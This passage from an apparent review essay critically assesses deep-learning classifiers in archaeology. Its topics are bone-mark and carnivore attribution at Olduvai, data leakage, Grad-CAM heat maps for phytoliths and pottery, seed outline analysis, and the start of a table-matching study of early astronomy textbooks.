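Earlier studies had reported similar or higher figures. In *Deep learning and taphonomy*, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2019) compared cuts that the same stone tools had made on bones with and without meat. In *Artificial intelligence provides greater accuracy in the classification of modern and ancient bone surface modifications*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish cut, tooth and trampling marks. Both built on a first study by Byeon and colleagues.

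| Study | Marks | Task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byeon and colleagues | 79 | Cut or trampling | 91% |
| Cifuentes-Alcobendas and Domínguez-Rodrigo, 2019 | 1,290 in the largest set | Cuts on bone with or without meat | 95% |
| Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2020 | 657 | Cut, tooth or trampling | 92% |
| Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2024 | 1,256 | Lion, leopard, hyena or crocodile | 88% |

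Cifuentes-Alcobendas and Domínguez-Rodrigo write that the network's accuracy in the first study, over 91 per cent, was more than 50 per cent higher than that of human experts. The 2020 article gives the experts' accuracy as 63 per cent, so the gap is 28 percentage points, or 44 per cent of the experts' score. Both the experts and the network judged one mark at a time, although experts would normally look at the other marks on the bone as well.

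The first study's sample was also small, with 42 trampling marks and 37 cut marks, which the 2020 article describes as highly selected. Even if all 79 marks had been used for testing, a score of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 83 to 96 per cent.

### Trampling marks classified as cuts

The 2020 test set contained 152 cut marks, 36 tooth marks and 23 trampling marks. A program that labelled every mark a cut mark would score 72 per cent. The published rates for each type imply that the best network identified all 152 cut marks, 30 of the tooth marks and only 7 of the trampling marks. It classified 9 of the other trampling marks as tooth marks and 7 as cut marks. These counts give an overall accuracy of 90 per cent, slightly below the published 92.

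Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues emphasise that the network rarely mistakes a cut for something else. At a site like Dikika, the more important error is mistaking trampling for a cut, which the network did with 7 of 23 trampling marks, or 30 per cent. Suppose a bone bed has 100 scratches, 5 made by hominins and 95 by hooves. At these rates, the network would classify about 34 scratches as cuts, and 29 of them would be wrong. Its accuracy on the test set doesn't reflect this problem, because most of the test marks were cuts.

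The team also ran the network on published photographs of disputed fossils. It classified most of the Dikika marks as trampling. It classified one mark as a cut with high probability in one photograph, but as a tooth mark in another taken at a different angle and magnification. The team blamed the quality of the images and called all these results preliminary. In the 2019 study, they had also used heat maps, a kind of saliency map, but these cannot show which of two conflicting answers is right.

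### Did leopards prey on *Homo habilis*?

In *Early humans and the balance of power*, Vegara-Riquelme, Baquedano and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2025) argue that *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest species in the human genus, was still prey. Their evidence comes from tooth marks on two fossils from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, the lower jaw OH 7 and the upper jaw OH 65. Live Science's *Leopards ate our ancient human ancestors' faces, AI analysis reveals* repeats the study's claim to have identified the predator with "unprecedented reliability".

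A second article, *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed the same marks with new models for two reasons. The best network of 2024 had identified only 45 per cent of the crocodile marks, despite an overall accuracy of 88 per cent. The team also acknowledge that their samples had been too small for a separate held-out set, so they could not be sure how well those networks would generalise.

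The new methods train a network through many small exercises, each with the same number of marks from every animal, so that the 544 leopard marks do not swamp the 124 crocodile marks. In meta-learning, the program first uses a few marks to adjust the network's weights w, and then measures the error of the adjusted weights on other marks. Over many exercises, it looks for starting weights that make this second error small:

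error after adjustment = L₂(w − α∇L₁(w))

L₁ is the loss on the first few marks, ∇L₁ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, α is the size of the adjustment, and L₂ is the loss on the other marks. On 195 held-out marks, the meta-learning networks were right 83 to 85 per cent of the time, and the other new method, few-shot supervised learning, was right 81 to 84 per cent of the time. Each ensemble in the table below combines several networks the team trained by one of these two methods. The single networks in the table are the ones the original claim was based on.

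| Model | OH 7, first mark | OH 7, second mark | OH 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Leopard, 97% | Leopard, 95% | Wolf, 75% |
| DenseNet201 | Leopard, 100% | Leopard, 99% | Leopard, 95% |
| VGG19 | Leopard, 100% | Hyena, 53% | Leopard, 46% |
| Few-shot ensemble | Leopard, 100% | Leopard, 88% | Leopard, 44% |
| Meta-learning ensemble | Leopard, 99% | Leopard, 93% | Leopard, 53% |

The team had decided to treat a classification as reliable only if both ensembles gave it a probability above 70 per cent. OH 65 fails this test, and the few-shot ensemble rated a crocodile almost as likely as a leopard, at 43 per cent. The article advises caution about this fossil, but its abstract says the results confirm that leopards were preying on both individuals. By the team's own standard, the evidence for leopards is limited to two tooth marks on the other individual's jaw.

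One network gave a 75 per cent probability that a wolf had marked OH 65, although the team say that a wolf could not have done so in that part of Africa. The probabilities for the animals in the training set always add up to 100 per cent, so a high figure means that a mark resembles one animal's marks much more than the others', even if something else made it.

The held-out score may also overstate accuracy on marks from new animals. Four leopards made all 544 leopard marks, and the team split the 2024 images at random, so marks from the same leopard, and even the same bone, could appear in both the training set and the test set. The 2025 article does not describe separating marks by animal either. Coins struck from one die raise the same problem. The team could avoid it by holding out one animal at a time, as Enoch's developers did with manuscripts.

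The experiments may also contain spurious cues. The leopards ate sheep and goats, the lions ate cattle and horses, and most of the hyena marks from the feeding trials are on deer bones. The researchers soaked the bones bitten by leopards and crocodiles in hydrogen peroxide, which bleaches bone, but used detergent for those bitten by lions and hyenas. A network could therefore learn to identify the carnivore from the bone's colour or texture instead of the shape of the bite. When the team randomly varied the colours during training, accuracy fell slightly, and they think the earlier networks had probably benefited from colour differences between the groups.

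Varying the colours does not remove differences in sharpness. The team photographed the fossils with an older Optika microscope and a three-megapixel camera, and used similar equipment for the marks made by one of the four leopards. They photographed most of the newer experimental marks with a newer, sharper microscope. If the networks associate softer images with leopards, they will be more likely to attribute the fossil marks to leopards, regardless of the marks' shape. Photographing the fossils again with the newer microscope would be a simple way to check this.

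Even a correct identification would show only which animal bit the jaw. Archaeology's *AI Analyzes Carnivore Tooth Marks on Human Ancestor Fossils* (2025) reports that Domínguez-Rodrigo thinks the leopards made the kill, because flesh-eaters would have had no interest in remains that another carnivore had already stripped. Zoologists can challenge this argument about animal behaviour without knowing anything about neural networks. For instance, leopards sometimes scavenge, and a body that no other carnivore had found would still have had its flesh.

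### The audit by Courtenay and colleagues

Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*, tested the general claim that deep networks can tell similar marks apart. They took three image sets from earlier publications, assessed their quality, trained networks on them again and tested those networks on new data.

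The networks did worse on the new data than the earlier research had suggested. Courtenay and colleagues concluded that all three image sets were "far from ideal for any type of analysis". They call for larger and better image sets, with similar numbers of each type of mark and a closer resemblance to fossils, and advise extreme caution until these exist.

Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues replied in 2025, in *Reassessing deep learning (and meta-learning) computer vision as an efficient method*, that the audit left too few images for training. By their account, its training set was only 20 per cent larger than its test set, and it used fewer than 10 images of some mark types for validation, the step in which researchers choose settings and decide when to stop training. With 600 images, such a split might leave 300 for training, 250 for testing and 50 for validation, while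 a common 70/30 split would provide 420 for training. They also report errors in the code that prepared the images, which they say biased the audit's networks.

For their own tests, they rebuilt the original models and compared them with versions designed to cope with poor images and overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training examples too closely. They used several methods:

- **Cross-validation.** They divided the images into parts and used each part in turn to test a model trained on the rest.
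- **Few-shot learning and meta-learning.** These methods need fewer examples, so the team could keep separate sets for training, validation and testing.
- **New marks.** They tested the rebuilt original models on images of marks made more recently.

The results hardly changed between methods, and the team conclude that overfitting did not produce the original scores. They add that the models are pilot studies, limited by the quality and number of the original images.

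This last point amounts to agreement with much of the audit's assessment of the data. Cross-validation cannot repair a blurred photograph or remove a spurious cue found throughout the dataset, so agreement between training methods is weak evidence that the networks used the right features.

The reply is stronger on the drop in accuracy. A network trained on fewer images will often do worse, so the audit's results may underestimate the original models' accuracy. The two teams could find out how much of the drop this explains by training networks on 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the images and testing each on the same held-out set. If accuracy were still rising steeply at 70 per cent, the smaller training sets would explain a good part of the drop. A third team could correct the alleged coding errors and rerun the audit without changing anything else.

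The new marks are the reply's best evidence, because their images did not exist when the original models were fitted. They weaken the claim that the models fail on any new data. But if the same laboratory made and photographed the marks in its usual way, they would not show how the models perform on images from elsewhere. To test that, an outside laboratory would have to feed bones to different animals, photograph the bones with its own microscope and send the images without labels.

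### Copies of the test marks in the training data

A related dispute concerns a 2018 experiment in which Domínguez-Rodrigo and Enrique Baquedano compared cut marks, trampling marks and crocodile bites. Researchers described each mark by 16 features, such as the shape of the groove, and a model used these descriptions to classify the marks. Before dividing the data into training and test sets, they enlarged it by bootstrapping, which means drawing marks at random and returning each one to the pool, so the same mark can appear many times.

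McPherron, who had led the Dikika study, and colleagues objected in 2022 that this could have inflated the accuracy. A small example shows why. Start with 100 marks, draw 1,000 rows from them, and put 700 rows in the training set and 300 in the test set. Each training row has a 99 in 100 chance of not being a copy of a particular mark. The probability that none of the 700 is a copy is:

(99/100)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

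A test row therefore has about a 99.9 per cent chance of having an exact copy in the training set. If someone had labelled the 100 marks by tossing a coin, no model could learn anything useful from the labels, but a program that looked up each test row among the training rows would still score over 99.9 per cent. On new marks, it would be right half the time. Researchers can avoid this form of data leakage by dividing the 100 marks into training and test sets before resampling within each set.

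Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2025), in *On bootstrapping, data overfitting and crocodiles*, call the concern reasonable but say that the data do not support it. When they repeated the analysis, the models were right 90 to 98 per cent of the time on the original 633 marks without bootstrapping, 88 to 98 per cent with bootstrapping after the split, and 86 to 98 per cent with bootstrapping before it. Bootstrapping before the split, which is the wrong order, therefore did not raise the scores here.

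They attribute this to repetition already in the data. Only 116 of the 633 descriptions were unique, and if the models used only the three features that accounted for most of the variation, there were just four unique descriptions. Most test marks would therefore have had an identical description in the training set even without bootstrapping.

If different tools on different bones keep producing the same description, this repetition is not a problem, because a new cut mark will probably fit the description too and the high score is justified. But if many of the marks came from a few tools or a few crocodiles, the score mainly shows that the model can recognise marks made by those tools and animals. Testing the model on marks from tools and animals that were not in its training data would distinguish the two explanations.

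Four combinations of features would also fit in a table that any archaeologist could read, so this classification hardly needs an opaque model. The difficult step comes earlier, when a person looks at the groove and decides how to describe it. Knowing which marks came from crocodiles may affect that person's descriptions, and no way of dividing the data afterwards will remove the effect. Analysts who did not know the cause of each mark could describe a sample again to measure it.

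### Fresh marks and old fossils

Neither dispute settles whether a classifier trained on fresh bone works on a fossil. After an animal bites a bone, other animals may trample it, sand may polish it, and minerals in the soil may corrode its surface over more than a million years. The 2020 article warns that more than five minutes of intensive trampling can erase the fine lines inside a cut mark and recommends using the classifier only on well-preserved bones.

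In *Testing the reliability of geometric morphometric and computer vision methods*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Vegara-Riquelme and colleagues (2025) report 81 per cent accuracy on tooth pits, but point out that all the modern reference sets consist of pristine marks on fresh bone, so none shows what a leopard's bite looks like after later processes have changed it. They also note that two equally accurate models can classify the same fossil mark differently, as happened with the second mark on OH 7. They still think that confidence can be high for well-preserved marks, such as some from Olduvai, if several models agree. But networks trained on the same fresh marks may all make the same error when a surface has changed.

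The 2026 database offers a more open way of comparing marks. Its team scanned 946 experimental marks in three dimensions: 411 cuts, 313 tooth marks, 132 trampling marks and 90 from hammerstones. They took 12 measurements of each, including depth, width and the angle of the groove. Their statistical models separated the types with 74 to 83 per cent accuracy, depending on the types compared. Many of the figures for image networks are higher, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The team published the data and code, and criticised the field for relying on closed databases and on methods that other researchers cannot repeat.

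Measurements like these let an archaeologist argue about a particular fossil. If erosion has widened a groove, she can estimate by how much, adjust the width and see whether the classification changes. With a photograph, she would have to guess how erosion had altered every pixel. But *A comparative bone surface modification database* also relies on recent bones, and a herd of cows made its trampling marks in half-hour sessions.

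Researchers can test part of the gap by ageing marks artificially. They could classify a set of known bite marks, tumble the bones in sand or soak them in acidic water, and then classify the same marks again. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues knew of only two computer-vision studies that had examined such changes, one on abrasion and one on chemical damage.

Ageing experiments cannot supply marks from extinct animals, such as the sabre-toothed cats that lived alongside early hominins in Africa. In *Computational simulations of potential Pachycrocuta bite damage*, Courtenay (2026) simulates the bite of an extinct giant hyena, starting from a heavily gnawed hippopotamus femur from Spain that is about 1.2 million years old. Simulated bites could eventually show how easily a classifier confuses an extinct carnivore with a living one. Until someone runs that test, a "leopard" label on an Olduvai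 fossil means only that leopard was the closest match among four living kinds of animal.

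## Identifying plant remains and pottery: do heat maps show the right features?

Archaeologists also use image networks to identify ancient crops and sort broken pottery. Specialists can usually name some of the features they look for, such as the small bumps on a cereal husk or the minerals in a pot's clay. Several teams have therefore made heat maps of their networks' classifications and compared the highlighted areas with those features. Where they match, the teams tend to conclude that the network has learned those features.

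Berganzo-Besga, Orengo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning black box and pattern recognition analysis using Guided Grad-CAM*, give a simple example of a heat map revealing a misleading cue. They trained a network to tell one cat from one dog, and it classified every test picture correctly. But all the cat pictures had a wooden interior in the background, and all the dog pictures had grass. A heat map highlighted the background, which suggested that the network was relying on it. The team confirmed this with a picture of a dog indoors, which the network classified as a cat.

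### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most heat maps in archaeology come from Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. An image network passes a photograph through many layers, most of which produce a grid of cells. In the last grid, each cell covers a large area of the photograph and holds a list of hundreds of numbers. The numbers at the same position in every cell's list form a channel. One channel might have high values wherever the photograph contains repeated curves, and another wherever it is dark.

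Grad-CAM first works out how much each channel matters for a chosen answer, such as "oat". For every cell, it calculates a gradient, the rate at which the network's score for oat, y, would rise if the channel's value Aₖ rose slightly in that cell. It averages the gradients over all N cells to get a single weight for the channel:

αₖ = [∂y/∂Aₖ(1) + ∂y/∂Aₖ(2) + … + ∂y/∂Aₖ(N)] / N

It then uses these weights to add up the channels in each cell i, and replaces negative totals with zero:

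map(i) = max(0, α₁A₁(i) + α₂A₂(i) + …)

Software usually divides the map by its largest value, stretches it to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, with red for values near 1 and blue for values near 0. Here is an invented example with four cells and two channels:

| Cell | Channel 1: value | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: value | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
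| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.3 | | −0.2 | | |

The top left cell gets 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so it is the reddest. But both gradients in that cell are zero, so a slight change there would not affect the score. The bottom left cell, where a rise in channel 1 would increase the score most, gets only 0.6. This is an extreme case, but averaging the gradients can move the highlight away from the cells that affected the answer.

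A map made of large cells cannot pick out a single bump on a husk. Guided Backpropagation supplies finer detail by tracing the score back through the network to individual pixels, discarding negative gradients on the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two results, so that the fine detail remains only where the Grad-CAM map is bright:

Guided Grad-CAM(pixel) = Grad-CAM(pixel) × Guided Backpropagation(pixel)

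### Wheat, barley and oat under the microscope

Berganzo-Besga and colleagues used these methods on phytoliths, microscopic bodies of silica that form in plants and survive long after the plants have decayed. Cereal husks leave sheets of joined phytoliths, which archaeologists use to study the origins of farming in the Near East. To tell wheat, barley and oat apart, analysts follow criteria that the archaeologist Arlene Rosen published in 1992. They examine small bumps called papillae, count the pits around them, and look at the wavy gap between neighbouring long cells, known as the wave pattern.

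The team's classifier is a VGG19, a common 19-layer image network. It divides a microscope photograph into tiles, classifies each tile, and assigns the photograph to the genus with the most tiles. It correctly classified 93.68 per cent of 190 test photographs.

*Experts against automation* (Ramsey, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) lists only eight plant samples for the collection's 378 photographs: two of oat, three of barley and three of wheat. The test photographs therefore probably show many of the same plants as the training photographs, and the score may not hold for new plants. The laboratory could check this by keeping all photographs of some plants out of training and testing the model on those. Its new imaging system, described in *Automating the bottleneck* (Pugliese, Kyle-Robinson and colleagues, 2026), should make that easier, because it can process 16 slides a week and the team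 samples several plants of a species where possible.

### What the 91 per cent measures

Berganzo-Besga and colleagues kept only the heat-map areas with Grad-CAM values of at least 0.75 and recorded which features those areas covered. One photograph could count towards several features. The article doesn't report who read the maps, how many readers there were or how often they agreed.

| Photographs of | Papillae | Pits | Shape of long cells | Wave pattern |
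|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat | 86% | 2% | 1% | 84% |
| Barley | 44% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Wheat | 10% | 1% | 38% | 95% |

The team's headline figure of 91 per cent is the average of the last column. It means the highlights covered the wave pattern, alone or with something else, in about nine photographs out of ten. ICREA's *From Invisible Plants to Visible Decisions*, a summary by a Catalan research institution, makes a stronger claim, calling the wave pattern the "primary decision-maker" in 91 per cent of cases. The maps do not support this. If the software scales each map in the usual way, a value of 1 marks only the brightest spot in that map, so even a misclassified photograph has a red area.

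The figure also needs a baseline, because waves run all through a sheet of husk cells and a highlight placed at random would often cover one. The team could measure how often by moving each highlight to a random position on the same phytolith and asking readers to record the features again, without telling them which highlights were real.

The results for papillae are more informative, because papillae are small and more than a third of the photographs have none. Where papillae were present, the highlights covered them in 94 per cent of oat photographs, 52 per cent of barley and 33 per cent of wheat. Random highlights would produce such a difference only if oat papillae were larger or more numerous.

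When the maps highlighted Rosen's features, Berganzo-Besga and colleagues took this as confirmation that the network had learned properly. When the maps highlighted the shape of the long cells, which Rosen had not listed separately, they treated it as a discovery. Some maps highlighted areas where they could identify no clear feature. They considered these cases too few to matter, but suggested taking them into account when retraining the network. Under these rules, hardly any map could have counted against the network unless it highlighted the background. The team could have avoided this by deciding in advance what share of unexplained highlights would be a bad sign.

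The proposed discovery, that long cells differ in shape between wheat, barley and oats, is easier to check than the network's reasoning. Researchers can test it by measuring long cells from known plants of each cereal. A highlight on the edge of a long cell cannot show whether the network used the cell or the wave beside it, because the two share that edge.

### Experts and the network on the same photographs

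Ramsey and colleagues sent 18 of the test photographs, six of each genus, to phytolith specialists. Twelve took part, and one did not finish. The network identified all 18 photographs correctly, while the specialists averaged 44 per cent correct (54 per cent for barley, 49 for wheat and 26 for oat).

The network's perfect score is not very surprising. With an accuracy of 93.68 per cent, it would get all 18 correct about three times in ten if the photographs were chosen at random. Ramsey chose a third of them for the large red areas in their heat maps, so the sample was not fully random.

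In about a quarter of their answers, the specialists called the phytolith unidentifiable, an option the network lacks. The published counts imply that when they did name a genus, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent for oat. Ramsey and colleagues add that the specialists could not refocus a photograph as they normally would a microscope, and may have taken less care than in their own research. Even so, the specialists were inconsistent. The survey accidentally included two cropped images of the same wheat phytolith, and five of the twelve specialists gave different answers for them.

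Ramsey and colleagues think the network did better partly because it gives each feature the right weight. The specialists relied mainly on the wave pattern for all three genera, whereas the network's heat maps for oat highlighted papillae and the wave pattern almost equally often, in 104 and 102 of the 121 photographs. The percentages, 94 for papillae and 84 for the wave pattern, make the difference look larger because the first covers only the oat photographs that contain papillae, while the second covers all of them.

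The survey instead casts doubt on the idea that the network works as experts do. If both rely on the wave pattern, yet the experts identified the right genus in only 44 per cent of cases, the network must be getting information from those areas that the experts are not. It may measure the waves more consistently, or it may respond to a property of the photographs unrelated to Rosen's criteria.

Ramsey and colleagues do not consider the network ready for archaeological material because they trained it only on clean modern plants. Like the carnivore classifiers, it would also have to assign anything unfamiliar, such as the husk of another grass, to one of its own categories. Its average confidence was above 98 per cent, so confidence scores may be of little use for spotting such mistakes.

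### Random weights and altered waves

A heat map can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This leaves a network unable to classify anything, so a map that explains its classifications should change completely.

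Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. Both of the failing methods tend to highlight edges in the photograph, whether or not those edges affected the model's answer.

This matters for the phytoliths because Guided Grad-CAM produced the crisp waves and bumps that the readers recognised. Grad-CAM still shows the general area, but in a standard VGG19 its map of a 256-pixel tile has only 8 × 8 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A reader may need finer detail to tell whether a highlight falls on a papilla or on the wave next to it, and that detail comes from the method that failed. The team could mix in maps from a network with random weights and ask readers to record the features in every map. If the readers also found the wave pattern in, say, 85 per cent of the random maps, the original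 91 per cent would mean very little.

Even a map that passes such a test shows only where something affected the score, not what the network calculated there. The numbers in a cell near the middle of the VGG19 grid can depend on pixels from almost the whole tile, although nearby pixels usually affect them most. A highlight on the correct wave could reflect its height, its spacing, the thickness of its edge or how sharply the microscope was focused. An archaeobotanist would accept height or spacing as a reason for an identification, but not the microscope's focus.

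Altering the photographs would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could blur a wave without changing its shape, or redraw an oat wave with the squarer outline of barley, and see whether the classification changes. The photograph of the indoor dog tested the cat and dog network in the same way. Berganzo-Besga and colleagues report no equivalent test for phytoliths. Their heat maps still help rule out a gross error, because the highlights fall on the plant tissue and not on the empty slide.

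### Minerals in Levantine pottery

Specialists in ancient ceramics grind a slice of pottery into a thin section that light can pass through, then examine its minerals under a microscope. They sort thin sections into fabrics, groups with similar ingredients and methods of manufacture, which help show whether a pot was local or imported. For *Interpretable Classification of Levantine Ceramic Thin Sections via Neural Networks* (2025), Capriotti, Devoto and colleagues trained two neural networks to recognise ten fabrics from six sites in the Levant, most of them from the Bronze Age.

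ResNet18, a network from the same family as those used on bones, reached 92.11 per cent accuracy. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to the others, reached 88.34 per cent. Both had first learned from everyday photographs. Without this pretraining, ResNet18 reached only 76 per cent and the transformer 61 per cent.

The team took eight images of each of 178 pottery samples and split the 1,424 images at random, with 80 per cent for training. Unless they kept each sample's images together, which they don't mention doing, a test image had seven companions that each had only a 20 per cent chance of also being in the test set. The probability that none of them was in the training set is:

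0.2⁷ ≈ 0.00001

For nearly every test image, the training set would therefore have contained another image from the same piece of pottery. This is the same kind of data leakage as with coins from one die.

Capriotti and colleagues report that ResNet18's heat maps highlighted the minerals that define each fabric. In the basalt fabric, for example, the maps highlighted the basalt fragments and left out other inclusions. The team also rotated two samples between polarising filters, which makes some crystals change colour or go dark. The highlights stayed on the calcite crystals even when these darkened, but mostly disappeared from dark quartz. This suggests that the model responds to calcite partly by the shape and edges of its crystals, but responds to quartz only when it stands out from the surrounding clay. A petrographer would know that a dark crystal is still quartz. The evidence is limited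 because these maps also come from Guided Grad-CAM, which brings out edges anyway.

For the vision transformer, the team used attention maps, which show how strongly each image patch draws on other patches but not how much a patch changed the final answer. The network has 12 layers, each with at least six sets of attention weights, called heads, so it produces at least 72 maps for every image. The team shows maps from one head for some fabrics and from a different head for others. If they chose the heads after seeing which ones highlighted the expected minerals, a good match was likely. They could instead choose one head using the training images and then report its maps for every test image.

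The networks' mistakes can also be compared with the specialists' difficulties. Both networks misclassified the same three images of one sample, mostly confusing two carbonate fabrics. One fabric has microfossils in its clay and the other has quartz, but this sample has both, and the specialists had also found it hard to classify. One sample proves little, but the team could ask petrographers to rate how hard each sample is to classify, then check whether the networks fail on the ones rated hardest. Capriotti and colleagues warn that saliency maps may not give a complete or precise explanation.

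### Tusayan White Ware: a more consistent typology

Archaeologists define pottery types themselves, so there is no independent answer to check a classification against, whereas a botanist knows which plant each phytolith sample came from. Potters in northeastern Arizona painted Tusayan White Ware with black geometric designs between about AD 825 and 1300. The designs changed over time, and archaeologists use them to date sites. Pawlowicz and Downum (2021), in *Applications of deep learning to decorated ceramic typology and classification*, trained a model to assign photographs of sherds to the existing types.

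Four specialists classified 3,064 photographs, and the researchers trained the model only on sherds whose type the specialists agreed on, which excluded roughly a fifth. *Sorting Shattered Traditions* defines agreement as a majority of the four, though other accounts suggest that all four had to agree. The university's press release, *Archaeologists teach computers to sort ancient pottery* (2021), reports that the model outperformed two of the specialists and was comparable with the other two. It adds that experts often disagree about a sherd's type, which a reviewer of the article called archaeology's "dirty secret".

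If the standard for this comparison was the specialists' consensus, a higher score means closer agreement with the group. If three specialists assign a sherd to the wrong type and a fourth gets it right, the fourth loses a point and a model that has learned the majority's habits gains one. Removing disputed sherds also leaves a training set of unusually clear examples. Many of the disputed pieces may be small or worn, but some could come from the years when one style was turning into the next. The model must still assign such sherds to a type, despite having had little training on them. Current Archaeology's *Using computer science to classify potsherds* (2021) suggests that the model could flag the hardest sherds for experts, which would be a safer use.

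If different analysts classify the sherds from two sites, differences between the sites may come from the analysts. Using a single model for both removes that problem, and Caulfield argues in *Sherd Alert*, a blog post from the chip maker Nvidia, that such comparisons are worthwhile even with a flawed standard. But if a type combines pottery from two periods, the model will combine them at every site, and agreement between sites could then look like confirmation of the type.

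Pawlowicz and Downum also suggest that such models could replace traditional typologies with direct comparisons between sherds. To support that, they would need evidence from outside the typology. Tree rings date the timbers of some excavated buildings in the region. Researchers could test whether the model's groupings of sherds from these buildings put the buildings in the right chronological order more often than the specialists' types do. If the groupings did better, the model would have found a pattern in the designs that the old types miss. Without such a test, the model can only be said to make an existing system more consistent.

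The press release calls the heat maps a visual record of the machine's "thoughts" and says the machine can describe its reasons, which experts often struggle to do. A red patch on a sherd marks part of the design, but two archaeologists who disagree about the type could both point to the same patch. One might argue that the lines are too widely spaced for an early type, and the other that they are too thick for a late one. The map cannot settle their disagreement because it does not measure the spacing or thickness of the lines.

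### Measuring the outlines of seeds

Archaeobotanists also use outline analysis, which makes the measurements explicit. In *Convolutional neural networks and outline analyses for archaeobotanical studies of domestication*, Bonhomme, Bouby and colleagues (2025) compared it with a VGG19 network on modern seeds and fruit stones of known identity. The task was to distinguish wild from domesticated olives, dates and grapes, and two-row from six-row barley.

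The older method places 360 points around the outline of a seed and describes their positions as a sum of simple waves. As t goes once around the outline, the coordinates are:

x(t) = a₁cos t + b₁sin t + a₂cos 2t + b₂sin 2t + …

y(t) = c₁cos t + d₁sin t + c₂cos 2t + d₂sin 2t + …

The first terms describe an ellipse, and the later ones add detail. Six sets of terms were enough here. A linear discriminant analysis then separates the two groups using another weighted sum, this time of the coefficients.

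The network was more accurate than the outline method in 419 of 560 runs (75 per cent). With the largest samples, it was more accurate by an average of 9.5 percentage points for grape pips in one view but by less than one point for date stones in side view, and the outline method was slightly more accurate for barley. The network also saved labour, since preparing an outline takes about a minute per photograph.

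Outline analysis has the advantage that researchers can turn its coefficients back into a shape. They can start with an average wild olive stone, change its coefficients in the direction that the analysis associates with domestication, and draw the result. If the stone becomes longer and more pointed, an archaeobotanist can ask whether growing conditions could have the same effect. A single coefficient such as b₄ has no everyday name, but researchers know that it describes the outline and can see what changing it does. Bonhomme and colleagues write that the best equivalent for the network is an activation map of each image.

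The network's higher accuracy does not prove that it measures shape better than the weighted sum does. It worked from small grey photographs, so it could also use texture and lighting, and the team had taken the photographs in various settings over twenty years. Bonhomme and colleagues suggest testing networks on simplified images. If a network trained only on black silhouettes were still more accurate than the weighted sum, it would be making better use of the outline. If the advantage disappeared, the original network's extra accuracy must have come from inside the outline, where the effects of the seed's surface and the photographic conditions are hard to separate.

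The distinction matters most for excavated seeds, because charring, drying and waterlogging can change their surfaces. Researchers have already charred modern grain to test how well outline methods work on it. They could also test the network on photographs of the same seeds before and after charring to measure how much of its accuracy survives. For some grape pips, they may need neither outline methods nor a network, since Bonhomme and colleagues note that a single ratio of two lengths can separate wild from domesticated pips almost perfectly.

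## Comparing astronomical tables in early printed books: explanations made for historians

For about 400 years, first-year students at almost every European university learned astronomy from the *Tractatus de sphaera*, a short textbook that Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote in Paris in the thirteenth century. It describes an Earth-centred cosmos. Later scholars added commentaries, further treatises and a growing number of numerical tables. The Sphaera project, at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, has collected 359 editions of the textbook and its adaptations printed between 1472 and 1650, with about 76,000 pages in total.

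Sacrobosco's own text does not teach students how to calculate a planet's position, but the added tables contain some of the mathematics. Historians can therefore use the tables to trace how mathematical astronomy spread and whether students in different countries came to learn the same methods. The project's researchers had already compared the written parts of the books and concluded that students across Europe were learning the same astronomy by the end of the sixteenth century, largely because authors elsewhere imitated textbooks from Wittenberg, the centre of the Lutheran Reformation.

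Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, then built a model that finds similar tables. They used explanations to check what it was matching before drawing historical conclusions from its results.

### Forty-eight million pairs of pages

Before algebraic formulas became common, astronomers expressed mathematical relationships as tables. One table that appears often in the collection concerns the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac. For each degree λ along that path, it gives the degree α of the celestial equator that rises at the same moment for an observer at the Earth's equator. In modern notation:

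α = arctan(cos ε × sin λ / cos λ)

Here ε is the angle between the two circles, about 23.5°. For λ = 10°, the formula gives 9°11′, which is also the figure in a Roman edition of 1585.

To find out which tables recur, a historian would have to compare every page of tables with every other. The collection has 9,793 such pages, which make:

9,793 × 9,792 / 2 ≈ 48 million pairs

Comparing the tables at one minute per pair would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, and many pairs need much longer. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, discusses two tables of the Sun's distance from the celestial equator. Oronce Finé, the royal mathematician in Paris, fitted his onto one page by giving a value for every degree. Christophorus Clavius, a Jesuit in Rome, used steps of a twelfth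 of a degree and needed nine pages. For the first degree of Aries, Finé gives 23 minutes and 22 seconds, and Clavius gives 24 minutes. Finé's value would round to 23 minutes, so the team infer that the two tables come from separate calculations.

### From printed digits to clusters

The team had no large set of labels showing which tables were alike, and only a few experts could have made one. They therefore trained a network to recognise single digits, which are much easier to label, and used the recognised digits to compare tables.

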